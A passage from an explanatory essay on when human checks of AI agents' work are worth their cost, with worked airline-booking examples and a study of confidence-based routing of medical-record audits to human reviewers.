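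This matters more as agents improve, because a reviewer who rarely sees a failure has less reason to stay alert. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time, an uncaught failure costs $300, and having a clerk check a result costs $2. Checking is worthwhile if the clerk catches 90% of failures, which saves $2.70 per check on average, but not if the clerk gets bored and catches only half, which saves $1.50.

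How far this happens with agents is uncertain. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on AI oversight is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Some of Anthropic's data suggest the opposite. Experienced users of its coding agent let it run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have switched from approving routine steps to watching for signs of trouble.

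### Cheap and selective checks

Moderate reliability can be enough if checking the agent's work takes little effort. A rule in the booking software checks every booking the same way, with almost no effort per booking. Some human checks are also quick, such as glancing at a picture to see whether it shows the right product.

Longer work tends to cost more to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, because verification requires scarce experts and the consequences of a decision may take a long time to appear. If an agent does several hours' work with an 80% success rate, and an expert needs an hour at $60 to review it, the review is worth its cost only if a failure would lose more than $300. A company might accept losses it would never accept on a short task, or decide that the work isn't worth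 delegating.

Checking only the doubtful cases costs less. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 audits of medical records. One question, for example, was whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level, and answers below a chosen level would go to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

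(share accepted × success rate on those) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

Chatrath and colleagues looked for the smallest share of cases that had to be reviewed to raise accuracy to 76%. Without review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but reaching the target required reviewing 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels and could meet the target only if every case was reviewed.

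These results assume that reviewers get 90% of cases right, which Chatrath and colleagues didn't measure. If that assumption holds, no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. The 76% target is also modest, since almost a quarter of the audits could still be wrong. The experiment is good evidence that agents with the same average success rate can need very different amounts of checking, but it doesn't show that selective review is enough for work that needs 99% reliability.

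### What to measure before removing a human check

Before an airline lets an agent change bookings without a clerk's approval, it should sort the requests by type and estimate the average and worst cost of an uncaught failure for each type, including the cost to customers. It also needs to know which actions it can undo and how long it usually takes to notice a mistake.

The airline next needs to measure the agent's success rate on many different recent requests of its own, in the harness it plans to use. If the agent handles 299 requests without a failure, the airline can be 95% confident that the agent's success rate is at least 99%. If the agent fails once, the airline would need about 470 requests for the same confidence. Running 30 requests ten times each doesn't give the same assurance, so Chatrath and colleagues count repeated runs of one case as a single case. They also set the rules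 for review on half of their cases and test them on the other half, because rules often look better on the cases used to choose them. One system, GLM-5.2, had an estimated reliability of 76.2% but didn't qualify for the 76% target, because an estimate so close to the target could easily be luck.

Repeated runs can help the airline decide what to do about failures. It could run 100 of the requests eight times each and count how many the agent always gets right, always gets wrong, or gets right only sometimes. If a request always fails, the airline can send it to staff or fix the rule behind it. For requests that only sometimes succeed, it can try retries or voting, on a copy of the database if the actions are hard to reverse.

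The clerks need testing as well. The airline could give them the same requests without the agent to see how often people make mistakes. It could also slip 50 bookings with known errors into their normal queue to measure how many failures the current check catches. If the clerks catch 20, the check protects much less than managers probably think, and removing it would change less than they fear, though it may be better to improve it.

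If the figures support removing the check, the airline could start with the requests whose failures cost the least and keep reviewing a random sample. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed review random samples even of results in which they have high confidence. With 10,000 requests a month, a 5% sample is 500 bookings. A rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3% would increase the expected failures in the sample from five to 15, enough to notice within a month or so. The airline should repeat the tests whenever the model, the tools or the booking rules change. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break a working agent, and one team kept its old models running for that reason.
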